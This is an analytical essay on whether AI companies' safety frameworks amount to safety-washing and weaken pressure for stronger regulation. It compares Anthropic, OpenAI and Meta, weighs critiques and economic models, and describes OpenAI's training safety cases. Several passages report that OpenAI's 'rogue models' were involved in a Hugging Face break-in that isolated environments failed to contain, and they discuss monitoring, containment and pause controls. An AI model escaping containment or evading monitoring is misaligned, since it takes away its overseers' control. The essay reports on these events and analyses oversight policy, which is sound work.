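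The best way to judge a charge of safety-washing is to compare a company's words with its conduct, not with a critic's ideal. A company that promises to monitor every training run but monitors only half has claimed more safety than it delivers, even if nobody knows how much monitoring would be enough. If its words were accurate and readers inferred too much, the result is false reassurance, not safety-washing. But the company has begun to safety-wash if it discovers the misunderstanding and leaves it uncorrected because it is useful. This test is narrower than Lyon and Montgomery's approach. Intent still matters for deciding how much to blame the people responsible.

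### What readers infer

The argument that frameworks falsely reassure the public has four steps. People see a company's framework, they infer that the company has the risk under control, they are wrong, and they act on the mistake. If any step fails, the framework has done no harm of this kind.

Legislators, safety researchers and prospective employees do see frameworks. The best direct evidence of what they infer is that some people close to Anthropic thought its pause commitment was firmer than it was. Karnofsky conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get this impression. These people were unusually well informed, so less expert readers could easily have made the same mistake.

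However, this was a mistake about how firmly Anthropic had committed itself, not about how dangerous its models are. Someone could have been sure that Anthropic would pause and still have feared what it was building. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that not all developers reported enough to protect the public, so frameworks had not fully reassured them.

In research on advertising, Lyon and Montgomery describe a "halo effect", in which a customer who learns that a company's products are organic assumes that it also uses renewable energy. Someone who reads about Anthropic's elaborate filters against biological weapons could make a similar mistake by assuming that the company watches its own research models just as closely.

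They also describe a way to measure the problem. An advertisement is misleading if people who have seen it hold more false beliefs than a similar group who have not. A researcher could test a framework the same way, by giving it to half of a group of legislative aides and asking all of them whether the company must stop if its safeguards fail. The framework's text contains the correct answer to that question. The aides' beliefs about the risk of catastrophe would be harder to score, because experts disagree about it.

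### Why the inference can be wrong

The third step has the most evidence. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warned that companies had often not deployed safeguards on models they used internally. OpenAI's unmonitored runs before the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms were lapses of this kind, and both companies had frameworks in force throughout. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the break-in also showed that isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models by themselves.

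In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, argued in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the frameworks themselves encourage overconfidence. They reviewed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They compared AI development to crossing a minefield, where a developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and somehow avoid the ones it cannot yet detect. Most of the companies had made some attempt at the first task, but the reviewers found almost nothing on the last.

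The reviewers' central complaint was that no company had a process for estimating the probability of its own failures. They wanted each company to estimate the chance that it would fail to foresee a danger, that its tests would miss the danger, or that its safeguards would not work, and to state how much risk it would accept after taking every precaution. Campos had made a similar complaint in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*.

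Anthropic promised to make "a compelling case" that it was not ignoring any single threat that carried substantial risk, but many small threats can add up to a substantial risk. Fifty independent threats, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, would together have a nearly 5% chance of causing one. Anthropic also left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not understand the subject well enough. The reviewers reasonably objected that a poor understanding of a danger is not evidence that the danger is small.

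The reviewers also found the wording overconfident and inserted the words they thought were missing. Google DeepMind, for example, had described safeguards for models that "pose" risks of severe harm, and the reviewers changed this to models that "we assess to" pose them. The difference matters because a dangerous model that passes the tests would not receive the safeguards. The reviewers made a similar correction to Anthropic's statement that the ASL-2 standard "is appropriate" for its models, but this example is less telling, since most readers know that a company is giving its own opinion.

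The review is persuasive about the missing numbers, but less so when it treats gaps in public documents as gaps in the companies' plans, because a company may keep some plans private. The reviewers suspect that developers avoid estimating the total risk because an honest figure would alarm investors and legislators. That is plausible, but a guess of 0.1% might also mislead people by reassuring them more than an admission of ignorance would. The reviewers reply that critics can at least dispute a published guess.

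Some of their criticisms are now out of date. In the same month, OpenAI replaced the version of its framework that they reviewed. Google DeepMind (2025) added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, and Anthropic must now state in its Risk Reports how high it thinks the risk is. A company can still make such a statement without giving a probability.

### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

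Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined the replacement more formally in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible or difficult for its users. In the version they chose, an object can allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action. For example, a speed bump requests that drivers slow down but doesn't force them to, while a locked gate refuses to let them through.

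The team sorted passages of OpenAI's framework in this way for the company's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They also compared the dangers OpenAI tracks with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled by MIT researchers. OpenAI requested some systematic testing in three of the categories and some research in another three, but the team found no demand for testing in any of them.

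This last result follows partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues remark that the framework is materially only a PDF file, so it is hard to see what wording could have counted as a demand. The count of categories is also a little unfair. Many of them, such as inequality and environmental harm, fall outside the scope of a policy on catastrophic danger, and OpenAI tests for some others, including bias, separately. The team also concluded that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" dangerous capabilities because it removed that level from the framework. But OpenAI had described the label as playing no practical role, so removing it encourages release only weakly.

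Their findings about authority are much stronger, and readers can check them without any theory. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group, decides what resources the work receives, and may reject the group's advice or make a decision without consulting it. The board may reverse the decision but does not have to. If the chief executive wanted to release a dangerous model and the board did not object, nothing in the framework would stop the release.

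The paper's title is therefore right about guarantees, but a rule that people can override may still influence what they do. OpenAI held Astra back under this version of the framework. California has begun requiring large developers to follow their frameworks, which gives the text more force than it had when Coggins and colleagues wrote. That requirement would do little to prevent an override, however, because the framework allows the chief executive to reject the group's advice.

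### Whether people act on the mistake

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Some of them might have declined a job at Anthropic or publicly opposed the company if they had known how easily it could change the policy, while others might have made the same decisions anyway. Nobody can tell from what these people recall how many decisions would have been different.

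A commenter on *Beware safety washing* described a similar effect, writing that people worried about AI had been "far too placated" by the existence of safety teams at big companies. This is one person's impression, though it came from within that community.

There is less evidence about governments. Coggins and colleagues note that the Australian Public Service has increasingly used Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models, and argue that a weak framework makes such products less trustworthy. They do not show that officials read the framework or chose Copilot because of it. Price, convenience and existing contracts with Microsoft could equally explain the choice. The fourth step is therefore reasonably well supported for people around Anthropic but remains a conjecture about public officials.

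### How far disclosure helps

Defenders reply that the companies admit what their frameworks lack. When it announced its training pause in August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than its Preparedness Framework. xAI acknowledged in its 2025 draft that its plans for loss of control were unfinished. A reader who takes these admissions seriously should not conclude that the companies have the risk under control.

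How much an admission helps depends on its detail and timing. In 2023 OpenAI honestly admitted that the scientific study of catastrophic risks had fallen far short of what was needed, but it did not say which training runs it was leaving unmonitored. It disclosed that gap after the break-in, too late for anyone to press for better monitoring before it. A general admission can even strengthen false reassurance if readers assume that a company so candid about its weaknesses must have fixed the serious ones.

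Publication also gives critics something to attack. Vanessa Burbano, who studies greenwashing, said in a Columbia Business School article that once companies report environmental data, watchdogs "have something to hold them accountable for". The MIRI reviewers and Coggins and colleagues could not have written their critiques if the AI companies had published nothing.

This benefit is real, but it depends on what the companies publish. Lyon and Montgomery describe economic models in which hiding bad news fails because a skeptical audience assumes the worst about any company that withholds information, unless the audience is unsure whether the company has the information. Outsiders are often unsure in this way about AI developers. If a developer gives no estimate of the risk that remains after its precautions, outsiders cannot tell whether it is hiding an alarming figure or has never calculated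 one, so its silence does it little harm.

Risk Reports are a more direct remedy, since a company that reports a high risk is not reassuring anyone about it. But reports can help prevent harm only if they are published in time. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* raises the concern that Anthropic publishes them every three to six months, so the public may learn about a danger after the company has taken the risk.

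### Tests for safety-washing

Economists argue, as Lyon and Montgomery explain, that outsiders can learn about a company's quality from an action only if the action is much easier for a good company than for a bad one. When a bad company can copy the action easily, both kinds take it and outsiders learn nothing. Publishing a framework is easy, so outsiders learn little from it about a company's commitment to safety. They can learn more from whether a company describes its rules accurately, keeps them when they become inconvenient, makes real sacrifices for safety, and lets others check its work, because these are harder to fake.

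The table applies these tests to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Meta's framework, published in February 2025, is the weaker example, since the MIRI reviewers considered Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks the stronger ones.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims match the text | Poorly before 2026, better since | Partly | Partly |
| Rules survive when they begin to bind | Mostly not | Mixed | Unclear from the 2025 text |
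| The company bears costs | Yes | Yes, often after accidents | Unclear from the 2025 text |
| Outsiders can check | Yes, with limits on publication | Yes, on a smaller scale | Mixed |

Anthropic did badly on the first test while its staff described the pause commitment as firmer than it was. It improved in February 2026 by saying openly that it would not follow some of its own recommendations if it had to do so alone.

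OpenAI has also claimed more caution than its rules required. It wrote in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that it was becoming "even more careful", but the document allowed it to continue developing a model that it still rated as high risk after applying safeguards. It could also continue work on a Critical model if the work was "safety-enhancing". Collman and colleagues pointed out that this might include training a model on human feedback, a standard part of building a commercial chatbot. In 2025 OpenAI announced "stronger requirements" for safeguards. They may well have been stronger, but the chief executive could still override the people who judged whether a model met them.

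Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe Meta had already identified and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta also considered only catastrophes whose causes it could trace and simulate in advance. A reader who heard that Meta would stop if its AI became too dangerous would not have known how narrow these conditions were.

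Anthropic does worst on the second test. Before it dropped its commitment to pause, it had already removed a promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. A company that seriously expects to keep an expensive promise will prepare for the expense, so this removal was a warning sign. In Anthropic's favor, it dropped the commitment openly and before any model had triggered a pause.

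OpenAI's record on the second test is mixed. It stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, after it had released o1, which it rated Medium for that risk. Under the old rules, a rating one level higher would have blocked a release unless safeguards lowered it. The timing is suspicious but does not establish a motive, because OpenAI had also argued that persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz was unpersuaded, replying that OpenAI was still responsible for its models even if society also had to respond. By contrast, when the Critical rule for cyberattacks began to constrain OpenAI in August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, though it could have waited for more evidence.

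Anthropic has borne costs for its classifiers and OpenAI for its delays, though much of OpenAI's slowdown followed accidents that would have forced any company to act. In September, Legum (2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*) called Amodei's proposals for a slowdown "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development. That was a fair challenge at the time, but in November Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining and paused new releases.

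Anthropic now does best on the fourth test. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) describes an arrangement, announced in October 2026, that gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. But Anthropic chose the categories, and it heavily redacted METR's November assessment.

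OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal safeguards in a pilot. Meta took part in METR's four-company study but refused to sign the European code. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. These talks deserve little credit until the body exists and can publish results that a member dislikes.

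Together, the tests support a charge of safety-washing against how Anthropic presented its pause commitment before 2026, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. The company gained trust from a promise that was weaker than many people had been told. The charge fits its current policy less well because the company has become more open about what it will not do. OpenAI has earned some of its reputation by delaying models, but it has described its framework in ways that make its leaders sound more constrained than they are. The case against Meta is narrower and rests mainly on how little its promise to stop would require.

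OpenAI also faces an outside check it did not choose. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued the company, alleging that it had deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. The cases concern what OpenAI told its customers, not its Preparedness Framework, and no court has yet ruled. Neely notes, however, that the states, like critics of frameworks, are challenging the accuracy of a company's safety claims.

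## Whether frameworks reduced pressure for stronger measures

False reassurance does political harm when it leads people to stop asking for more protection. This is one form of displacement, a fall in demand for stronger measures, or in effort toward them, because a weaker one exists. The Non-displacement premise is that frameworks have caused little displacement.

Whether frameworks reduced pressure for stronger measures depends on how today's demand for strict rules compares with what it would have been if developers had never published frameworks. Suppose a legislature has a 20% chance of passing a strict licensing law. Frameworks did serious damage if the chance would have been 50% without them, but they helped if it would have been 10%. The strength of existing laws therefore cannot by itself show whether frameworks displaced stronger ones.

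Frameworks could displace stronger measures by influencing public opinion or lawmakers, or by taking up safety advocates' time and money. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a framework that voters have never heard of cannot reassure them, but helping to write it may still take up three years of an advocate's time.

### How a company can head off a law

Campaigning for a law is expensive, so a company can sometimes prevent the law by voluntarily doing just enough that a campaign is no longer worth the cost. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) cites the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, among others, who argue that this can leave society better off because everyone avoids the expense of making the law.

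In a hypothetical example, a law would be worth 100 to the public, and a campaign for it would cost 30 and certainly succeed. If the company adopts a framework worth 50, campaigners can gain another 50 by spending 30, so they carry on. If the framework is worth 70, they would gain only 30, which just covers the cost, so they stop. The company therefore offers 70 and avoids the stricter law. The public is no worse off than if it had campaigned, since the law would have left it with 70 after the cost of the campaign.

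This happy result depends on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Situation | Real value of the framework that ends the campaign | Expected value of campaigning with no framework |
|---|---|---|
| The law is certain to pass | 70 | 70 |
| The law has a 50% chance of passing | 40 | 20 |
| Campaigners mistake a framework worth 20 for one worth 70 | 20 | 70 |
| Campaigners count only half of the public benefit | 40 | 70 |

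The second row supports the incrementalists. When a law is unlikely, a modest framework that people can depend on is better than an expensive campaign that will probably fail. But if the chance of a law falls below 30%, nobody would campaign even without a framework, so the company no longer needs to offer anything to prevent a campaign.

In the third row, the public loses 50 from false reassurance. The fourth row may apply to AI because a catastrophe could harm people outside the campaign, including in other countries. The table also assumes that the framework lasts. A company that can weaken its framework after the campaigners move on may save itself much more than 30, and restarting a campaign takes time.

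Delay is harmful in itself. In their 2017 paper *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the economists Egorov and Harstad modeled how activists, companies and regulators respond to one another over time. They found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. Delaying a rule on food packaging by a year does limited damage, but AI models may become several times as capable in that time.

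### Experiments on voluntary and painless measures

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether people ask for less regulation when companies act voluntarily. They ran experiments on voters, activists reached through the conservation group Audubon, and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect on activists matters most for the example above, since activists would have to run the campaign.

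The effects were strongest when every company in an industry joined the program. Some AI developers still have no framework, so displacement may be weaker in AI than in an industry with full participation. But the leading American developers all have one, and a legislator might consider only them.

A team at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities measured a similar effect in six experiments, published in 2019. Some participants could choose only whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Others could also choose, or had already considered, a "nudge" that would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

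| How participants met the nudge | Support for the tax without it | Support for the tax with it | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alongside the tax | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| Alongside the tax, second experiment | 72% | 63% | No |
| Alongside the tax, with its costs stressed | 46% | 38% | No |
| Alongside the tax, with its costs stressed, third experiment | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Before the tax | 61% | 43% | Yes |
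| Before the tax, among graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Before the tax, final experiment | 70% | 60% | No |

Support fell in all seven comparisons, by 8 to 19 percentage points. Expertise did little to prevent the drop, which also occurred among policy graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs influencing public policy. A nudge about retirement savings left support for the carbon tax at 44%, so the participants were not simply reluctant to choose two policies at once.

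In the final experiment, the team also tested a remedy by telling some participants that the nudge would do little about total emissions. Their support for the tax was 72%, compared with 60% among those who considered the nudge without this information. Support for the nudge itself hardly changed. If the same holds for AI, developers could publish frameworks without greatly reducing pressure for stronger measures, provided they and the frameworks' supporters said plainly how little a framework achieves by itself. Akash Wasil asked supporters to do this in 2023.

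Dana and Nadler ran two studies of what happens to support for a law after companies adopt the practice it would require, such as selling only cage-free eggs. People might conclude that the companies have dealt with the problem, or they might realize for the first time that it calls for regulation. The results suggested that corporate announcements can increase support for legislation rather than reduce it, though the effect depended on a person's political views. Dana and Nadler thought legislators could use corporate endorsements when informing the public.

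The results may differ because the studies asked people about different policies. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would extend the companies' practice to everyone, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the voluntary program. If that explains the difference, company frameworks could raise support for laws that require frameworks and lower support for licensing or an enforced pause.

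Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on AI frameworks, and the carbon tax results may not carry over well. A carbon tax raises people's own bills, so a painless alternative is attractive, whereas strict AI rules would fall first on a few companies. Participants also read about both policies and decided within one survey, while real campaigns last for years, during which an accident can change people's minds more than any policy document. The experiments make displacement plausible but do not show how large it would be in AI.

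### Lawmakers and the companies that lobby them

State legislators kept pushing for stronger measures after developers had published frameworks. In August 2024, nearly a year after Anthropic's first policy, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. New York's legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky deployments the following June. Both measures failed when they reached the governor, so if frameworks reduced pressure at that stage, they would have had to influence the governors or the companies lobbying them. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. He did not argue that company policies made the bill unnecessary.

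Developers did oppose strong bills. OpenAI wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047 in August 2024 to oppose the bill, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic had asked in July for a sharp reduction in the state's power to act before harm occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

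In its policy at the time, Anthropic voluntarily promised to pause before its models caused harm, but it did not want the state to be able to compel something close to this. It reasoned, coherently, that the science was young and a regulator might write the wrong rules. But this position might have been harder to defend for a company with no voluntary promise to point to.

In August 2025 OpenAI came closer to offering other commitments in place of state regulation when it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed SB 53 the next month without a general exemption of that kind. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, which mostly required things the company already did. Economists would expect this, since a company that has already paid for a safeguard gains if the law makes its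 rivals pay for it too.

Frameworks probably did not cause this lobbying, though they may have given some companies a better argument. Meta opposed SB 1047 before it had a framework, and companies have ample commercial reasons to resist strict rules. Anthropic's position has also moved toward stronger measures, since Amodei's 2026 plan for slowing development would let the government block dangerous training runs.

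Critics have also used companies' own frameworks against them. After the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) described experts comparing OpenAI's conduct with its policy. One of them, Nathan Calvin, pointed to the Preparedness Framework's rule requiring a halt at Critical cyber capabilities. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached that level.

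The criticism may not have affected OpenAI's decision. But without a framework, Calvin would have had to persuade people that a halt is sometimes necessary, as well as that one was necessary then. OpenAI had already conceded in writing that a halt is sometimes necessary, so in this case the framework more likely increased the pressure than reduced it.

### What safety advocates worked on instead

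The most specific accusation that frameworks displaced pressure for stronger measures concerns the people who worry most about AI. Oliver Habryka had wanted them to press policymakers for direct limits on AI from the start. In February 2026, he recalled that others had thought it was too early and had preferred to build organizations that could test for dangerous capabilities and to help companies and governments write commitments based on the tests.

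Habryka said that most of the field's resources went into these organizations and commitments. When someone challenged this, he estimated the share at around 60% of talent and funding. He offered the figure as his impression and did not show how he arrived at it.

The challenger thought Habryka was overstating the share, because many people, including those at Redwood Research, had continued to work on understanding misaligned models and reducing the danger from them. The challenger also thought that METR and Apollo Research had moved away at least a year earlier from the strategy Habryka described. Habryka agreed that others had kept doing different things, but he saw few places working on misalignment outside the companies. He was also unsure what METR's current strategy was, though he appreciated that its staff had begun to call openly for regulation.

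A METR employee answered that the organization had not taken many experienced researchers from other safety work. The employee said that only two or three current staff had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining, and that METR paid attention to this when hiring. Another participant named fourteen people on the staff list who had long been part of the AI safety community and would probably have joined a related project otherwise. The METR employee replied that most of them had come from policy work, grantmaking or university, and so did not count as technical safety researchers.

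Both could be right, because they were counting different things. METR was answering a complaint that it had drawn people away from technical research. Displacement depends on how many of these people would otherwise have campaigned for stronger measures, which nobody in the exchange estimated. A policy specialist or grantmaker is more likely to have done so than an engineer.

The share of work on evaluations and commitments that would otherwise have gone into campaigning for a slowdown makes a large difference. Suppose that, of every 100 hours of safety work, 60 went into evaluations and commitments and 5 into the campaign. If a tenth of the 60 hours would otherwise have gone into the campaign, it would have had 11 hours instead of 5. With half of them, it would have had 35. Even if Habryka's 60% is exactly right, it is compatible with either result.

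Some of the redirected work also helps campaigners. METR's employee described its purpose as making sure the world isn't taken by surprise and being ready to inform a stronger political response if the will for one appeared. People who want to slow AI down regularly cite METR's measurements of how fast it is improving. A fair account would subtract this help from the hours lost, though the measurements arrived in 2025, too late for campaigners in 2023.

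### Whether there was an appetite to displace

Holden Karnofsky's main defense is that there was little pressure for stronger measures for frameworks to reduce. He had seen almost no support for an immediate halt, and hardly any interest among policymakers in limiting the size of training runs, as opposed to requiring companies to report large ones. Paul Christiano made a similar judgment in 2023, writing that he mostly saw voluntary policies discussed where the likely alternative was less action.

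Habryka thought policymakers had shown more interest in regulating the risk directly, or in thresholds based on computing power, than in rules that depended on elaborate tests. The disagreement is partly about words, since a law can use computing power to decide who must file a report without limiting anyone's training. California's law uses computing power this way. That makes Karnofsky's description more accurate for the laws that passed, but it is little evidence of what legislators would have supported if more people had asked them.

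The weak point in Karnofsky's defense is that low demand for a pause does not show whether frameworks reduced pressure for stronger measures. Demand would be low if few people had wanted a pause in the first place, but also if frameworks had displaced a great deal of support for one. One commenter made this objection with deliberate exaggeration, imagining Amodei apologizing for having helped to make a pause look unthinkable. The commenter thinks developers are partly responsible for creating political will and should not treat it as something outside their control.

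Separating the two explanations requires knowing how much demand for stronger measures existed before frameworks could have affected it. The Future of Life Institute's call for a pause is a useful starting point because it came six months before the first framework. Frameworks therefore cannot explain why no developer complied, and could only have stopped demand from growing afterwards.

Habryka said in 2026 that political support for slowing AI was close to what he had considered most likely in 2023, or perhaps a bit above it, though he had never expected much. This is some evidence that frameworks did not greatly reduce that support, and it counts against the claim that they destroyed a movement that was about to succeed. It does not settle the matter, because his forecast may already have allowed for the frameworks' influence.

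The 2026 calls to slow development, including those from company leaders, also came after three years of frameworks. If frameworks greatly reduced pressure for stronger measures, the effect ended with that summer's accidents. They may instead have had a weaker effect, delaying serious demands by a year or two. Such a delay would be hard to detect now but could still matter a great deal.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

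OpenAI's guidelines of September 28, 2026 extended the demand for evidence from finished models to the training that produces them. 卜 described the guidelines in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. One would not expect OpenAI to go beyond its existing framework in this way if frameworks made developers complacent.

Before starting or continuing a frontier run, the training team writes a safety case, which has to cover how the training discourages bad behavior and how the company contains and monitors the model. A colleague from outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent that the team must answer.

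Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety, and a research head or vice president, review the result, and each can veto the run. If staff do not respond to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a flaw that could undermine the safety argument, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must immediately begin its procedure for pausing every affected run. The guidelines also tie the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run to that run's safety, and require OpenAI to publish what it learns from serious incidents.

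These rules fill several gaps in the Preparedness Framework. They apply to training itself, whatever capability threshold the model has reached, and they require a positive argument for going ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as pause advocates had wanted in 2023. The rules are still much less than an end-to-end safety plan, because they do not set an acceptable level of risk or explain what OpenAI would do if no safety argument for a superhuman model ever succeeded. OpenAI conceded that it would be hard to make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

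The framework did not prevent this fuller plan, but probably did not lead to it either. OpenAI had relied on thresholds for almost three years before the Hugging Face break-in exposed how little they covered. In August it was already acting on the new principle. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company held back its largest planned training run while it ran smaller ones to gather more evidence that its models were aligned. The guidelines formalized and extended what OpenAI had begun doing in an emergency.

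The timing also fits the theory of preemption. OpenAI published the guidelines the day before AI executives were due at the White House, while members of Congress were working on a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous systems. A company would have had good reason to tighten its own rules then if it wanted to make such a law look unnecessary or if it was frightened by its own models, and both motives may have been present. Either way, the guidelines could displace a law if legislators trust them more than they should.

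Their dependability came into question within weeks. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety case program. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and wrote that their dealings with outside experts had followed the rules at the time. They feared that the firings had left their former colleagues afraid to speak, and they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

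The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, and OpenAI may have had reasons that its authors did not know or accept. But the worry about fear applies directly to the new guidelines, because an employee who writes a dissent has to tell senior colleagues that an expensive training run may be unsafe, and a frightened employee may soften the dissent. In November OpenAI published another account of its protections, including a section on incident response and disclosure, so it had not abandoned the work, but its staff still had no legal right to stop a run.
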